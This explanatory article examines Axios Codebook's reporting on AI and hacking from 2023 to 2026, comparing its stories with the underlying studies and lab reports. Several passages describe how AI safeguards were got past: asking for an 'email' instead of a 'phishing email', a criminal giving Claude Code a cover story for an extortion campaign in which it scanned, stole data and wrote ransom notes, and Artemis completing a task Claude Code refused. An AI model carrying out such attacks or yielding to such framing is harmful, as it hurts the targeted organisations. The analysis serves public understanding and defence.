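# Axios Codebook's coverage of AI and cybersecurity, 2023 to 2025

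## The newsletter, its author and its subject

Axios Codebook was an email newsletter about cybersecurity from Axios, a US news site that started in 2017. It ran from March 2018 to February 2025, with one long gap, and then continued as Axios Future of Cybersecurity. Sam Sabin has written it since August 2022. In those years AI became one of its main subjects, and Sabin's sources disagreed about what hackers would do with it. Some thought AI makes existing hackers faster at what they already do, while others thought attacks running largely without people were close.

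### From Codebook to Future of Cybersecurity

The newsletter's first author was Joe Uchill, who had reported for The Hill and covered cybersecurity for the Christian Science Monitor, according to Talking Biz News. The first issue went out on 27 March 2018. Uchill (2018) complained in *Axios Codebook* that the market already had plenty of people who frighten readers into clicking, and that 30 years of this had not made security much better.

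That July, Axios (2018) published a guide to reading cybersecurity news. Its first rule was that a possible attack isn't necessarily a likely one. The example was a wire story advising people to wrap their car key fobs in tin foil. Thieves can clone a fob, but they would also need to know which car it opens, and at some point stealing the car by conventional means is easier. Axios also told readers to consider simple possibilities before complex ones, because most breaches start with phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious links. Both rules also apply well to claims about AI and hacking.

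Uchill left at the end of 2019, and his author page, Axios' *Joe Uchill*, lists his last issue as 5 December. A week later the tech editor, Scott Rosenberg, stood in. In an item about where security and AI workers live, Rosenberg (2019) included a one-line warning that adversaries might use AI to automate large-scale attacks. He gave no evidence for it, and ChatGPT was not released until almost three years later. Axios then produced Codebook every Wednesday for about a year with the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation. On 3 March 2021, Axios (2021) told readers that day's issue would be the last for now.

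Sabin came from Politico to revive Codebook, with a background more in policy reporting than in engineering. *Axios hires Politico's Sabin to cover cybersecurity* (Roush, 2022) reports that Sabin studied business journalism and political science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, graduating in 2016, and then covered local tech news at DC Inno and tech policy at Morning Consult. Sabin moved to Politico in early 2021 and worked on its morning cybersecurity newsletter, among other coverage.

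The new Codebook started on 16 August 2022, with issues on Tuesdays and Fridays. Sabin (2022), writing in *Axios Codebook*, most wanted to cover attacks on critical infrastructure, state-backed hackers (groups that investigators link to a government), ransomware gangs and abuses of data privacy. AI was not on the list, which was published about three months before ChatGPT came out.

In the last issue of *Axios Codebook*, on Friday 28 February 2025, Sabin (2025) announced a new name and a weekly schedule. The renamed newsletter, *Axios Future of Cybersecurity*, followed on Tuesday 4 March. In that issue, Sabin (2025) listed "the rise of AI-driven cyber threats" among its main subjects, along with the politics of cybersecurity in Washington and the role of hacking in wars.

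The Codebook name had been gone for eight months when Axios (2025) sent out the issue of 12 November, the day before Anthropic published its report on Chinese hackers. Strictly speaking, then, the coverage of November 2025 is not Codebook's, but the reporter and the house style were the same, so it makes sense to read the two newsletters as one run of work. The newsletter was still running in November 2026, when Axios (2026) published an issue with the same layout and labels.

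### How an issue handles a technical claim

An issue runs from about 1,100 to 1,800 words. It opens with a lead story, headed "1 big thing", followed by a few shorter ones. It then gives one-line links to other outlets' reporting, sorted into Washington, industry and hackers, followed by something light, such as an item about a New Hampshire cat that turned up 700 miles away in Michigan. The weekly version added a security tip and a "Threat spotlight" on a new hacking technique or finding.

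Each story consists of short paragraphs with fixed labels. Axios calls the style Smart Brevity and sells training in it. A training handout, the University of Illinois' *Smart Brevity* (2023), divides it into four parts: a teasing headline of fewer than six strong words, a short and memorable first sentence, a line of context under "Why it matters", and an offer to "Go deeper". None of the four parts is for qualifications. Sabin's stories include them after the claim, usually under "Yes, but" or "Reality check".

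An item in the first weekly issue is a good example. The research lab Mitre had tested R1, a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, on its knowledge of offensive hacking and in a simulated attack. R1 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes prose and code on request. Sabin first reported that an LLM had achieved a "nearly perfect score" for the first time. One line later, under "Why it matters", Sabin called it "the perfect score". The next paragraph gave the actual figure, more than 90% of the questions. Sabin then reported the view of Mitre's researchers that LLMs were turning from assistants into increasingly autonomous threats. Sabin waited until the "Reality check" after that to explain that R1 was much slower than OpenAI's GPT-4o, taking 31 minutes over the tasks, and that real-time use of such skills remained very limited. The last paragraph mentioned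 that Mitre had not yet tested whether the model could exploit actual vulnerabilities, which is probably what readers most needed to know.

That item contains everything needed for a fair judgement, but the order is a problem because readers may stop before the "Reality check". Axios HQ's *Smart Brevity® powers clear communication*, a sales page for the method, puts the average reader's attention at 26 seconds. Axios listed that first weekly issue as 1,704 words and 6.5 minutes long. At that pace, a reader covers about 114 words in 26 seconds, and the "Reality check" starts after roughly 155. The 26 seconds is a marketing figure for messages in general, and subscribers to a security newsletter may be more patient. But research on other kinds of news supports the same concern. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial, cites earlier findings that headlines and main claims are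 the most shared parts of a story and frame the rest of it.

The labels can also mislead a reader who takes them literally. In the last Codebook, the "Reality check" in a story about federal job cuts was that some government cyber defenders were staying in their jobs out of loyalty to the mission. The label marked a turn in the story rather than a test of anyone's evidence.

### Readers and sources

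In 2022 Sabin wanted to reach everyone, "including the not-so-tech-savvy", and asked readers to complain about jargon. By March 2025 the intended readers were executives learning to fend off hackers, federal officials trying to help them, and curious people in between. They also included security staff, since the new format was billed as covering what was on the minds of officials, business leaders and their cybersecurity teams. People who set budgets and policies want to know what a threat means for them, so a story written for them tends to focus more on consequences than on method.

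Sabin mostly interviews people from security companies and AI labs, and former officials. In March 2024, Axios (2024) named five sources in a lead story on the theft of AI secrets. None worked at an AI developer, although the story was about AI developers. Three had held government posts, at the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the White House. The other two worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and the R Street Institute, a think tank.

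Axios gets much of the newsletter's material before anyone else does. On 14 January 2025 Axios (2025) led with a federal plan on AI security threats, using documents "shared exclusively with Axios", and followed it with a startup's $36 million funding round, which the startup had "first shared with Axios". Early access gives a reporter time to read the document and interview the people behind it, and it gives the newsletter something its competitors lack. But it also narrows the range of people quoted. Axios quoted four people on the federal plan: two from the agency that published it, one from a company that contributed to it, and one from a company that had hosted an exercise leading up to it. On the funding round, it quoted the startup's chief executive. Outside experts can hardly criticise a document they haven't seen, so the first story, which is the one most people read, tends to appear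 without their views.

Companies have their own reasons to share. In August 2024 the security firm TrustedSec published a notice, *Axios Codebook* (2024), advertising that Codebook had quoted its founder, David Kennedy. Codebook had already described this pattern in a piece on Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used web-security software that a security firm unveiled with a dedicated logo and website. Axios (2019) called Heartbleed both a security nightmare and a "professionally branded marketing event", and thought the pairing had set the default for later research.

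The same incentive affects threat-intelligence reports, the published accounts of who is attacking, how and against whom. The research article *A tale of two cybers* (2020) compared commercial reports with those of independent research centres and found that firms neglect attacks on civil society groups, which can't pay for high-end defence. It concluded that commercial reporting works "as much as advertising as intelligence". According to the article, firms look at only some threats and publish on only some of those. This is evidence that firms are selective about which attacks they describe, not that they describe them falsely. AI labs now publish threat-intelligence reports about misuse of their own models, and the selection problem is arguably worse there because outsiders can't see the logs.

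Axios also does business with some of the companies it covers. In October 2025 Axios (2025) used the newsletter to invite readers to an evening in Lisbon with IBM. A month later Axios (2025) promoted its own event with the chief executive of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, just above a lead story based on estimates from Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection.

The largest arrangement is with OpenAI. On 15 January 2025 Axios (2025) announced a three-year deal under which OpenAI would pay for local newsletters in four cities, ChatGPT would answer questions with attributed summaries of Axios stories, and Axios would get access to OpenAI's technology. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), the deal also lets OpenAI train models on Axios's free stories, and Axios does not mention the deal in most of its coverage of OpenAI.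 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, told CJR that the contract does not mention editorial independence because both sides assumed it. Axios has continued to report damaging allegations against OpenAI, and there is no public evidence that the deal affected Sabin's work. Readers would still want to know about the deal when a story relies on OpenAI's account of its own models.

### AI as a tool and AI as a target

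"AI and cybersecurity" covers two subjects that are easy to confuse. Hackers can use AI to carry out attacks, or they can attack AI systems.

An LLM can write phishing emails and malicious code. Developers train their models to refuse much of this, and getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent is called a jailbreak. An AI agent goes further than a chatbot by using tools and taking many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Hackers misused one such agent, Claude Code, in a campaign that its developer, the AI company Anthropic, reported in November 2025. Defenders use the same tools. AI can help red teams, for example, which attack systems with permission to find their weaknesses.

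Two more terms matter for judging any report of an attack. Attribution is the judgement of who was behind it, which investigators usually give with a level of confidence because they can be misled. In a story that drew on Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, Sabin noted that other countries' hackers could disguise their work with known Russian tactics. Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints. A report that includes them gives outsiders evidence to test and lets other organisations check whether the same attackers got into their systems.

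The federal plan of January 2025 concerns the other subject, AI as a target. It came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, with contributions from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. It responded to the worry that flaws in AI systems could let attackers poison a model, steal confidential information or take control of autonomous agents, and that any company running a model in its products would inherit the flaw. The plan had one checklist for reporting attacks in progress and another for newly found vulnerabilities. Much of it came from two rehearsals in 2024. Microsoft hosted one in Virginia, and the AI company Scale AI hosted the other in San Francisco, with a simulated AI security incident aimed at the financial sector. Taking part was voluntary. Axios pointed out in its "Reality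 check" that CISA's future was unclear because a new administration was six days away and Republican Senate leaders were calling for the agency's abolition.

The March 2024 story on stolen secrets is also about targets. The Justice Department had just indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI technology and sharing it with two Chinese companies. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that AI secrets are especially exposed because a thief can quickly reuse stolen AI code, whereas someone who steals a chip design still has to build the hardware. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advises companies, had found that some smaller firms "just haven't thought about it at all". Neither story is evidence on whether AI is making hackers better at hacking.

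In some cases, an AI service is both the target of an attack and a tool for further abuse. In the last Codebook, Sabin covered Microsoft's lawsuit against a network the company calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that members used stolen customer credentials to get into accounts with access to AI services, bypassed the safeguards, and resold the access with instructions for making illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities.

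That issue's lead story covered a related confusion between AI safety and AI security. The US and UK had declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, and the UK had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sabin wrote that experts "universally agree" that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning. AI safety is defined more loosely. Some use it to mean that a system works reliably, as when a self-driving car stops at a red light, while others include bias, deepfakes and jailbreaks.

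"Universally" is a strong word for a story that names only two experts, both from security companies. One of them, Chris Sestito of the AI security firm HiddenLayer, warned against drawing the line between AI safety and AI security too rigidly. He feared that people would treat safety as a censorship issue, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He also doubted that the renaming would change much, since earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". The agreed definition of AI security covers only the model as a target. Oddly, this means that if someone jailbreaks a chatbot and uses it to break into a bank, the break-in counts as a failure of AI safety, on the broader view, but not of AI security.

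## The view that AI makes existing hackers faster

The more cautious of the two views is that hackers use AI for work they already do, such as writing phishing emails, researching targets and fixing code. In this view, they work faster and spend less, but their attacks are of familiar kinds, so familiar defences still work. The view also holds that AI helps experienced hackers more than beginners, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the methods are old.

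### The first cases

On 3 January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT came out, Axios' *Hackers could get help from the new AI chatbot* described ChatGPT as a launching pad that makes hackers faster. Users still needed some knowledge of coding and attacks to notice its mistakes. The evidence at that point came from security researchers' own tests. Check Point, a security firm, asked it for a phishing email and got a plausible one, with a warning that the request might break the rules.

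A week later, Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* covered three real cases that Check Point had found on underground forums in December 2022. According to Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), one poster shared a program that finds 12 common types of file, zips them and sends them unencrypted to a server. Another shared a script that encrypts files. A third was building a dark-web marketplace, though the published code only fetched cryptocurrency prices. Axios repeated Check Point Research's description of the tools as "pretty basic", and neither reported a victim.

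Axios made the encryption script sound closer to usable than Check Point had. Check Point thought the script could become ransomware if someone fixed its "script and syntax problems", which Axios described as "a few minor problems".

The criminal who wrote that script went by USDoD and said it was his first. He already sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies, but he used ChatGPT to get a skill he lacked, so "faster" doesn't fully describe how it helped him. Check Point Research went further and wrote that many cybercriminals using OpenAI's tools "have no development skills at all". A few forum threads are weak evidence for that claim, and Axios left it out.

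### Two phishing studies

In August 2023, Axios' *Codebook* (2023) reported that IBM researchers had bypassed several chatbots' safeguards without much coding skill. On 24 October, under the headline "ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good", *Codebook* (2023) led with IBM's next study, an experiment on roughly 1,600 employees of a global healthcare company. Half got a phishing email written by IBM's professional hackers, and 14% of them clicked the link, compared with 11% of the half who got one written by ChatGPT. The hackers usually need about 16 hours to write such an email, while generating one with ChatGPT took five minutes.

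The test doesn't establish which email was better, though IBM declared the humans the winners "by the narrowest of margins". With 800 people a side, the click rates of 14% and 11% represent about 112 and 88 clicks. If the two emails were equally good, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap due to chance) would be √(0.125 × 0.875 × 2/800), or about 1.65 percentage points. The observed gap of 3 points is 1.8 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of 2. Two equally good emails would produce a gap at least that big about 7% of the time. Rounding adds more doubt, since the gap before rounding could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points. The test also compared only one email from each side, so even a clear win would have been weak evidence about human and AI writers in general.

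The time saved is the clearer result, but the estimate is rough. The 16 hours include research by IBM's team, who found a blog post about the company's new wellness programme, read staff reviews of it on Glassdoor and identified its manager on LinkedIn. ChatGPT did no such research. It listed the general worries of healthcare workers and wrote about career advancement. People who write phishing emails for a living developed the five prompts through "experimentation and refinement". The five minutes don't seem to include that work, so a beginner would probably have needed longer.

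Axios reached much the same conclusion in the story's "Yes, but" section. It said ChatGPT would probably only speed up experienced hackers for now, because users need background knowledge to write workable prompts. This is the plainest early statement of the view. The story included IBM's statement that it had not seen wide use of generative AI in real campaigns, but left out the finding that employees reported the ChatGPT email as suspicious more often than the human-written one. Axios also said two other companies had pulled out after seeing what ChatGPT wrote, but according to IBM, they did so after reviewing both emails.

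Two years later, Axios published much more alarming figures. Sabin (2025) wrote in *AM Deep Dive* that a Microsoft report had found a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for lures "that didn't use AI". Microsoft (2025) gave the 12% as the rate for "standard attempts". Microsoft hadn't run the experiment itself, and its report cites a study by researchers at Harvard and elsewhere.

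*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is that study. It had 101 participants in four groups of about 25. In the group that got a lightly adapted piece of spam, 12% clicked, which is three people. In the group that got an email written by human experts, 54% clicked, the same rate as for the fully automated AI emails. Sabin's description of the 12% is therefore wrong, because the experts' email didn't use AI either.

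The gap between 54% and 12% was probably due in large part to how well the emails suited their readers. The AI tool searched the web for each person's projects and interests, and the experts wrote about research jobs for an audience of students and researchers. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites four earlier studies for the claim that personalised phishing generally works better than untargeted phishing.

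The two studies' success rates for AI phishing, 11% in the first and 54% a year later, are not directly comparable because the settings were different. The human experts' rate also went from 14% to 54%, and human experts did not become four times better in that year. IBM tested staff at a company. Heiding and colleagues recruited people around universities with a $5 gift card, asked for their affiliation and field, fed both to the tool, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. A fairer way to compare the studies is to look at how AI did against human experts in each. The later study found a tie, but with 25 people a group it could not have detected a difference much smaller than 28 points.

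The later study's time and cost figures are good evidence for the "faster" view. Heiding and colleagues researched four targets and wrote the emails by hand, which took about 34 minutes per target. With AI doing the work and a person checking it, the time fell to under three minutes, and full automation cost about four cents an email. The models' safeguards were easy to get around. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but usually wrote one when asked for an "email".

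### How AI labs find misuse

Experiments show what AI could do for a hacker, but Axios's coverage of how hackers actually use it relied heavily on threat-intelligence reports from the companies that run the models.

Such a report starts with suspicious accounts, which the lab's investigators may find through their own monitoring or a lead from another company. In the first big case, Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 hacking groups. It saw activity from infrastructure it had tied to some of them and told OpenAI, which looked for the matching accounts.

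Investigators then try to work out who is behind an account. They compare its language, working hours, targets and technical traces with what security firms have published about known groups. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. In another, the users wrote in Korean and worked hours that fitted North Korea, but OpenAI declined to attribute the activity to North Korea on its own evidence. The lab bans the accounts, shares indicators of compromise with other companies, and publishes some of the cases.

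OpenAI sees only what people type into its own models, and it repeatedly notes that it cannot verify what happened off its platform. Many requests, such as translating text or fixing code, look the same whether or not the user is a hacker. OpenAI also can't see what a group does with another company's model unless that company shares its findings. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, nobody else may see how they use it. Careful hackers have good reason to do this, so the reports probably overrepresent careless ones.

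The claim that the hackers using AI are existing ones has another problem. A search that starts from known groups will mostly find known groups. Someone who took up hacking last month with a chatbot's help has no earlier record to match. Companies that sell AI models also benefit from finding that their models gave hackers nothing new. That finding may well be true, but it needs support from people who don't sell AI models.

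### What the companies reported

In February 2024 Axios' *Nation-state hackers are already using AI chatbots* covered joint research by Microsoft and OpenAI on five groups from four countries:

- Forest Blizzard, from Russian military intelligence, researched satellite and radar technology that could matter in Ukraine.
- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for think tanks to target and drafted phishing emails to experts.
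- Crimson Sandstorm, linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, wrote code and phishing emails and asked how to disable antivirus software.
- Charcoal Typhoon, from China, worked on hacking tools and phishing messages.
- Salmon Typhoon, also from China, looked up intelligence agencies and prominent people, much as one would with a search engine.

Axios added that the companies had seen no "AI-enabled cyberattacks", by which it meant attacks that an LLM carries out on its own. Microsoft's own statement was broader and more guarded. It had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques, and no significant attacks using "the LLMs we monitor closely". Axios left out the restriction to monitored models, though that restriction is the main weakness of the evidence. The original reports also include more detail on how little the groups gained. When Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that might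 be malicious, the model declined. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) compared the activity with earlier red-team tests, in which GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond public tools that don't use AI.

That October, a month before the US election, Axios published *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024), which was mostly about political influence campaigns. Its one sentence on hacking covered attempts to steal OpenAI employees' credentials, including by a China-based group. The story left out most of the evidence on hackers in OpenAI's report. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and networks since the start of the year. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the suspected Chinese group that phished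 its staff had also used its models to research vulnerabilities and write code. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, described an Iranian group, Storm-0817, that used ChatGPT to debug malware and help with the server code for controlling hacked devices.

Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) appeared a year later, nearly nine months after Axios announced its own deal with OpenAI. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that hackers were mostly improving existing tactics, not inventing new ones. He also said that when groups use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of what they are doing. For example, one cluster of Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that it wanted to run on DeepSeek. Axios usefully included this caveat, which limits what readers can conclude from Nimmo's finding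 about tactics.

By then OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, and it mainly concluded that they were adding AI to their existing workflows. When a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests failed, the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The Chinese-language accounts polished phishing emails in several languages but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also discussed how to encrypt their traffic in detail but used a simple fixed key. A scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to write fraudulent messages and to assign its workers' desks and dormitory places.

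Axios closed by saying that the campaigns "didn't seem to be very effective, per the report". OpenAI supports this for an influence campaign with counts of followers and views. For the hacking cases, it assessed whether its models had given anyone new capabilities rather than how effective the campaigns were. A group that gains no new capability can still break into more companies by sending more emails with fewer mistakes, as the "faster" view would lead one to expect.

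Google's November 2025 report fits the view less well. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) described two malicious programs that use an LLM while they run. Google found one, PromptFlux, by searching a public malware-scanning site for code that contacted Gemini, Google's model. PromptFlux uses Gemini to rewrite its own code, and its author still seemed to be testing it. Russian military hackers had already used the other, PromptSteal, against Ukrainian targets. Its operators can steer it with written prompts, and because it relies on an open-source model, Google can't add safeguards.

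Axios balanced this with Google's remark that both programs were "pretty nascent", and with incident responders who said most attackers still relied on phishing and stolen passwords. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) challenged the "faster" view more directly than Axios did, announcing a "new operational phase" in which adversaries no longer used AI only for productivity. Three months later, though, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) summed up the last quarter of 2025 mainly as productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. PromptSteal shows that something new was possible, but not that it was common.

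### "AI didn't create new hackers"

By autumn 2025 the newsletter was repeating this view routinely. On 23 September Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that attackers were mostly using AI to amplify existing tactics. However, its detailed examples showed other problems, including a chatbot for McDonald's job applicants whose administrator password was "123456", a case of AI as a target. One of its two outside experts, Vikram Thakur of the security firm Symantec, also said that attackers no longer "need to know how to code". If he was right, AI does more than speed up people who can already hack.

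Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Sabin's 23 December summary of the year, opened by claiming that AI "didn't create new hackers" but made existing ones faster, cheaper and harder to stop. The examples mostly support this. North Korean workers used AI to pass as other people in remote job interviews, Russian state hackers used it on malware code, and ransomware gangs reportedly had chatbots negotiate with their victims. Sabin also cited Anthropic's November report on Chinese hackers, and noted that every case still needed a human operator, "for now".

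But the next line of the story was that the barrier to launching a cyberattack had "already fallen dramatically", which is hard to reconcile with Sabin's opening claim. If the barrier has fallen that far, some people who couldn't hack before now can. None of the examples involved counting hackers or asking how they had started, so the opening claim was more of a summary of who had been caught.

The most direct support so far for the claim about people came in August 2026, when Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported on a study by Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco. Talos had collected chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Because the logs came from hackers and covered tools from several companies, they aren't limited to one company's view as the labs' reports are, though they over-represent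 people who make mistakes. Experienced hackers gained a lot, for example by automating the search for unreported flaws. Novices could build tools but struggled to get any further.

One case does not fit this view neatly. A French-speaking hacker, whom Cisco believed to be a novice-to-intermediate software developer, used AI to turn public information about a serious flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. It scanned 9,180 hosts and took credentials and source code from 54 systems. This person could presumably program a little already, but got well past the point where Cisco's other novices got stuck.

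## The view that largely automated attacks were close

The other view was mainly a forecast. People who held it could accept that most hackers in 2025 used chatbots as assistants, but they expected AI agents to soon do most of an attack, from finding a way in to sorting the stolen data, because AI models were getting better at hacking. One person would then be able to run many attacks at once.

The best argument for this view was the trend during 2025. The newsletter's evidence came from an exam in March, student competitions in August and a working university network in December, and Anthropic reported a serious criminal case in between. Each test was closer to a real attack than the last, though each left out something that makes real attacks hard.

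### From an exam to competitions

The exam was Mitre's test of DeepSeek's R1, which was slow but got over 90% of the questions right. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions as multiple choice, which Axios didn't mention. A model can pass such a test by recognising the right technique in a list. The test doesn't measure whether the model can find the weak machine on a network, run the commands, notice that one has failed and try something else.

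Axios also reported, more relevantly, that R1 could change its plans during a simulated attack. But in their abstract, Kouremetis and colleagues highlight the progress of other models, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral, in that simulation.

Hacking competitions test whether a model can do the work that attacks require. On 5 August 2025 Axios led with the competition results of Claude, which Anthropic, the model's developer, had shared with Axios in an exclusive preview. Keane Lucas, of Anthropic's red team, had entered Claude in PicoCTF on a whim in March. PicoCTF is the largest capture-the-flag contest for school and college students, who break into systems, decrypt files and take malware apart. Lucas pasted the first challenge into the chatbot word for word, and once he had downloaded one tool, Claude solved it instantly. Claude finished the contest in the top 3%.

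In another contest, Claude solved 11 of 20 increasingly hard challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten, which put it in fourth place. It might have been first at one point if Lucas hadn't missed the start by a few minutes. These are impressive results for a general-purpose model with very little help. However, PicoCTF entrants include middle-school pupils, so finishing in the top 3% doesn't show how Claude compares with professionals.

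Axios went further and wrote that AI agents were already doing "near-expert" offensive work. It cited a contest by Hack the Box, which runs hacking exercises. Five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, while "just 12%" of human teams solved all 20. The gap between 63% (five in eight) and 12% is misleading because the AI teams only had to solve 19 challenges to be counted, while the human teams had to solve 20. No AI team solved all 20, because every one got stuck on the last challenge. A fair comparison would need the share of human teams that solved at least 19, which Axios didn't give.

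The figures don't show that humans were better either. If each of the eight AI teams had independently had a 12% chance of solving everything, there would still have been about a 36% chance (0.88⁸) that none of them did.

Some of Claude's failures were odd. One challenge in a contest for college teams began with an animation of fish swimming across the screen. A person can stop the animation with a keyboard shortcut, but Claude had "no idea what to do", according to Lucas, and lost track of its task.

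The same story mentioned in a single line that Xbow, an AI agent from a Seattle startup, had just reached the top of the global leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform where people report flaws in real companies' systems. This was arguably stronger evidence, although even these companies had invited people to look for flaws.

A competition is easier for the model than a defended network in several ways. The organisers have put a flaw in each challenge, so the player knows there is something to find and roughly where it is. The flag confirms success, and a wrong guess usually wastes only time. An intruder in a company may have to search thousands of machines, most of them with no usable flaw, and then get from one machine to the next. A single mistake that alerts the defenders can end the attack. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones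 and colleagues, 2025) points out that most real breaches involve live systems, where attackers reuse stolen passwords, trick users, or combine several configuration mistakes.

### A criminal case and a forecast

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), also from August, described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

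Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses. It helped collect passwords and move through the networks, and it disguised malware as Microsoft tools. After extracting the data, it sorted the records, worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic put the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one place but wrote elsewhere that some exceeded $500,000.

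The criminal had given Claude Code a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods, rules for prioritising targets and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic still concluded that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

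This was the best evidence from 2025 up to that point that criminals were doing more than asking AI for advice. But Anthropic didn't count how often the criminal stepped in, which would have been the most useful figure for judging how automated the campaign was. It also printed simulated versions of the instructions and ransom notes instead of the originals, and gave the technical indicators to partners. Klein's main point, that one sophisticated person could now do the work of a team, also fits the view that AI makes existing hackers faster.

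On 25 October Sabin wrote that hackers were "on the verge" of fully automated attacks. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, expected state-backed hackers to build tools that automate everything from spotting flaws to launching customised attacks. He was unsure only whether this would take three, six or twelve months. The story includes no reasoning for these estimates. Venables is a partner at Ballistic Ventures, which invests in security companies.

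Most of the other evidence in that story was about phishing, cloned voices and hackers who use AI as what Google's Sandra Joyce called "a buddy". Sabin also cited a survey in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. The survey came from Deep Instinct, which sells AI-based security, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Sabin summed up Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings as hackers using models to write code and research attacks. That summary leaves out what was new in the extortion case, which would have supported the story's opening claim much better.

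### Artemis and the December warnings

By 16 December, Axios was reporting that attacks carried out by AI alone looked "unavoidable". The best new evidence it cited was that Artemis, an AI agent built mainly at Stanford, had beaten nine out of ten human researchers at finding flaws in a university network.

Lin and colleagues had tested Artemis and ten paid security professionals on about 8,000 machines in a university's computer science networks. Artemis is software that coordinates existing models. A supervisor assigns tasks, sub-agents carry them out, and a checker tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Artemis and the professionals all started with the access of an ordinary student. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers scored only Artemis's first ten hours.

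Each flaw's score was its technical difficulty plus a severity weight, which ranged from 1 point for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. The best human scored 111.4. One version of Artemis, running a mixture of models, came second with 95.2, just ahead of a human with 90.0. Nine of its 11 submissions were valid. If the researchers had only counted valid findings, this version would have come third.

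Lin and colleagues mention in their abstract that "certain" versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. People associate that low price with this result, but the version that beat nine of the ten humans cost $59 an hour, so it saved almost nothing. The $18 version ran on GPT-5, scored 53.2 and beat five of the humans, and only 55% of its submissions were valid.

Artemis had trouble with tasks that needed a graphical screen. Eight of the ten humans found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control web page, while Artemis reported lesser flaws on the same page and moved on. It also mistook failed logins for successful ones. But it got into an old server that the humans gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load the page. It could follow up to eight leads at once, whereas one of the best humans noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

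Axios's short account omits the most important condition, which is that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The test therefore showed that Artemis could find and exploit flaws on a real network, which no student competition could show, but not that it could do so against people trying to stop it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for proper statistical tests. OpenAI partly funded the work with an unrestricted gift, and four of the authors hold positions at Gray Swan AI, an AI security company.

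Claude Code refused the task outright, but Artemis, which used the same underlying model, did not. This finding deserved more attention than it got. Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to the surrounding software and the prompts. If they are right, a determined hacker could get past such refusals without changing the model.

The issue's other evidence was statements from companies. Irregular, which stress-tests AI labs' models, reported "growing evidence" that models were getting better at working out how programs function, writing exploits, combining several flaws and breaking codes. It said models had struggled with "basic logic" eighteen months earlier. Axios included no scores. OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably pose a high risk, which Axios explained as greatly reducing the skill and time a user needs for certain attacks. Strictly speaking, that warning is about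 models helping people carry out attacks, not about attacks that need no user.

Axios then added, under "Reality check", that fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach", since attacks still needed specialised tooling, human operators or jailbreaks.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so attackers wouldn't necessarily win even if AI agents were about to become good hackers. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, told Axios in August 2025 that people needed to start "getting models to do the defenses as well".

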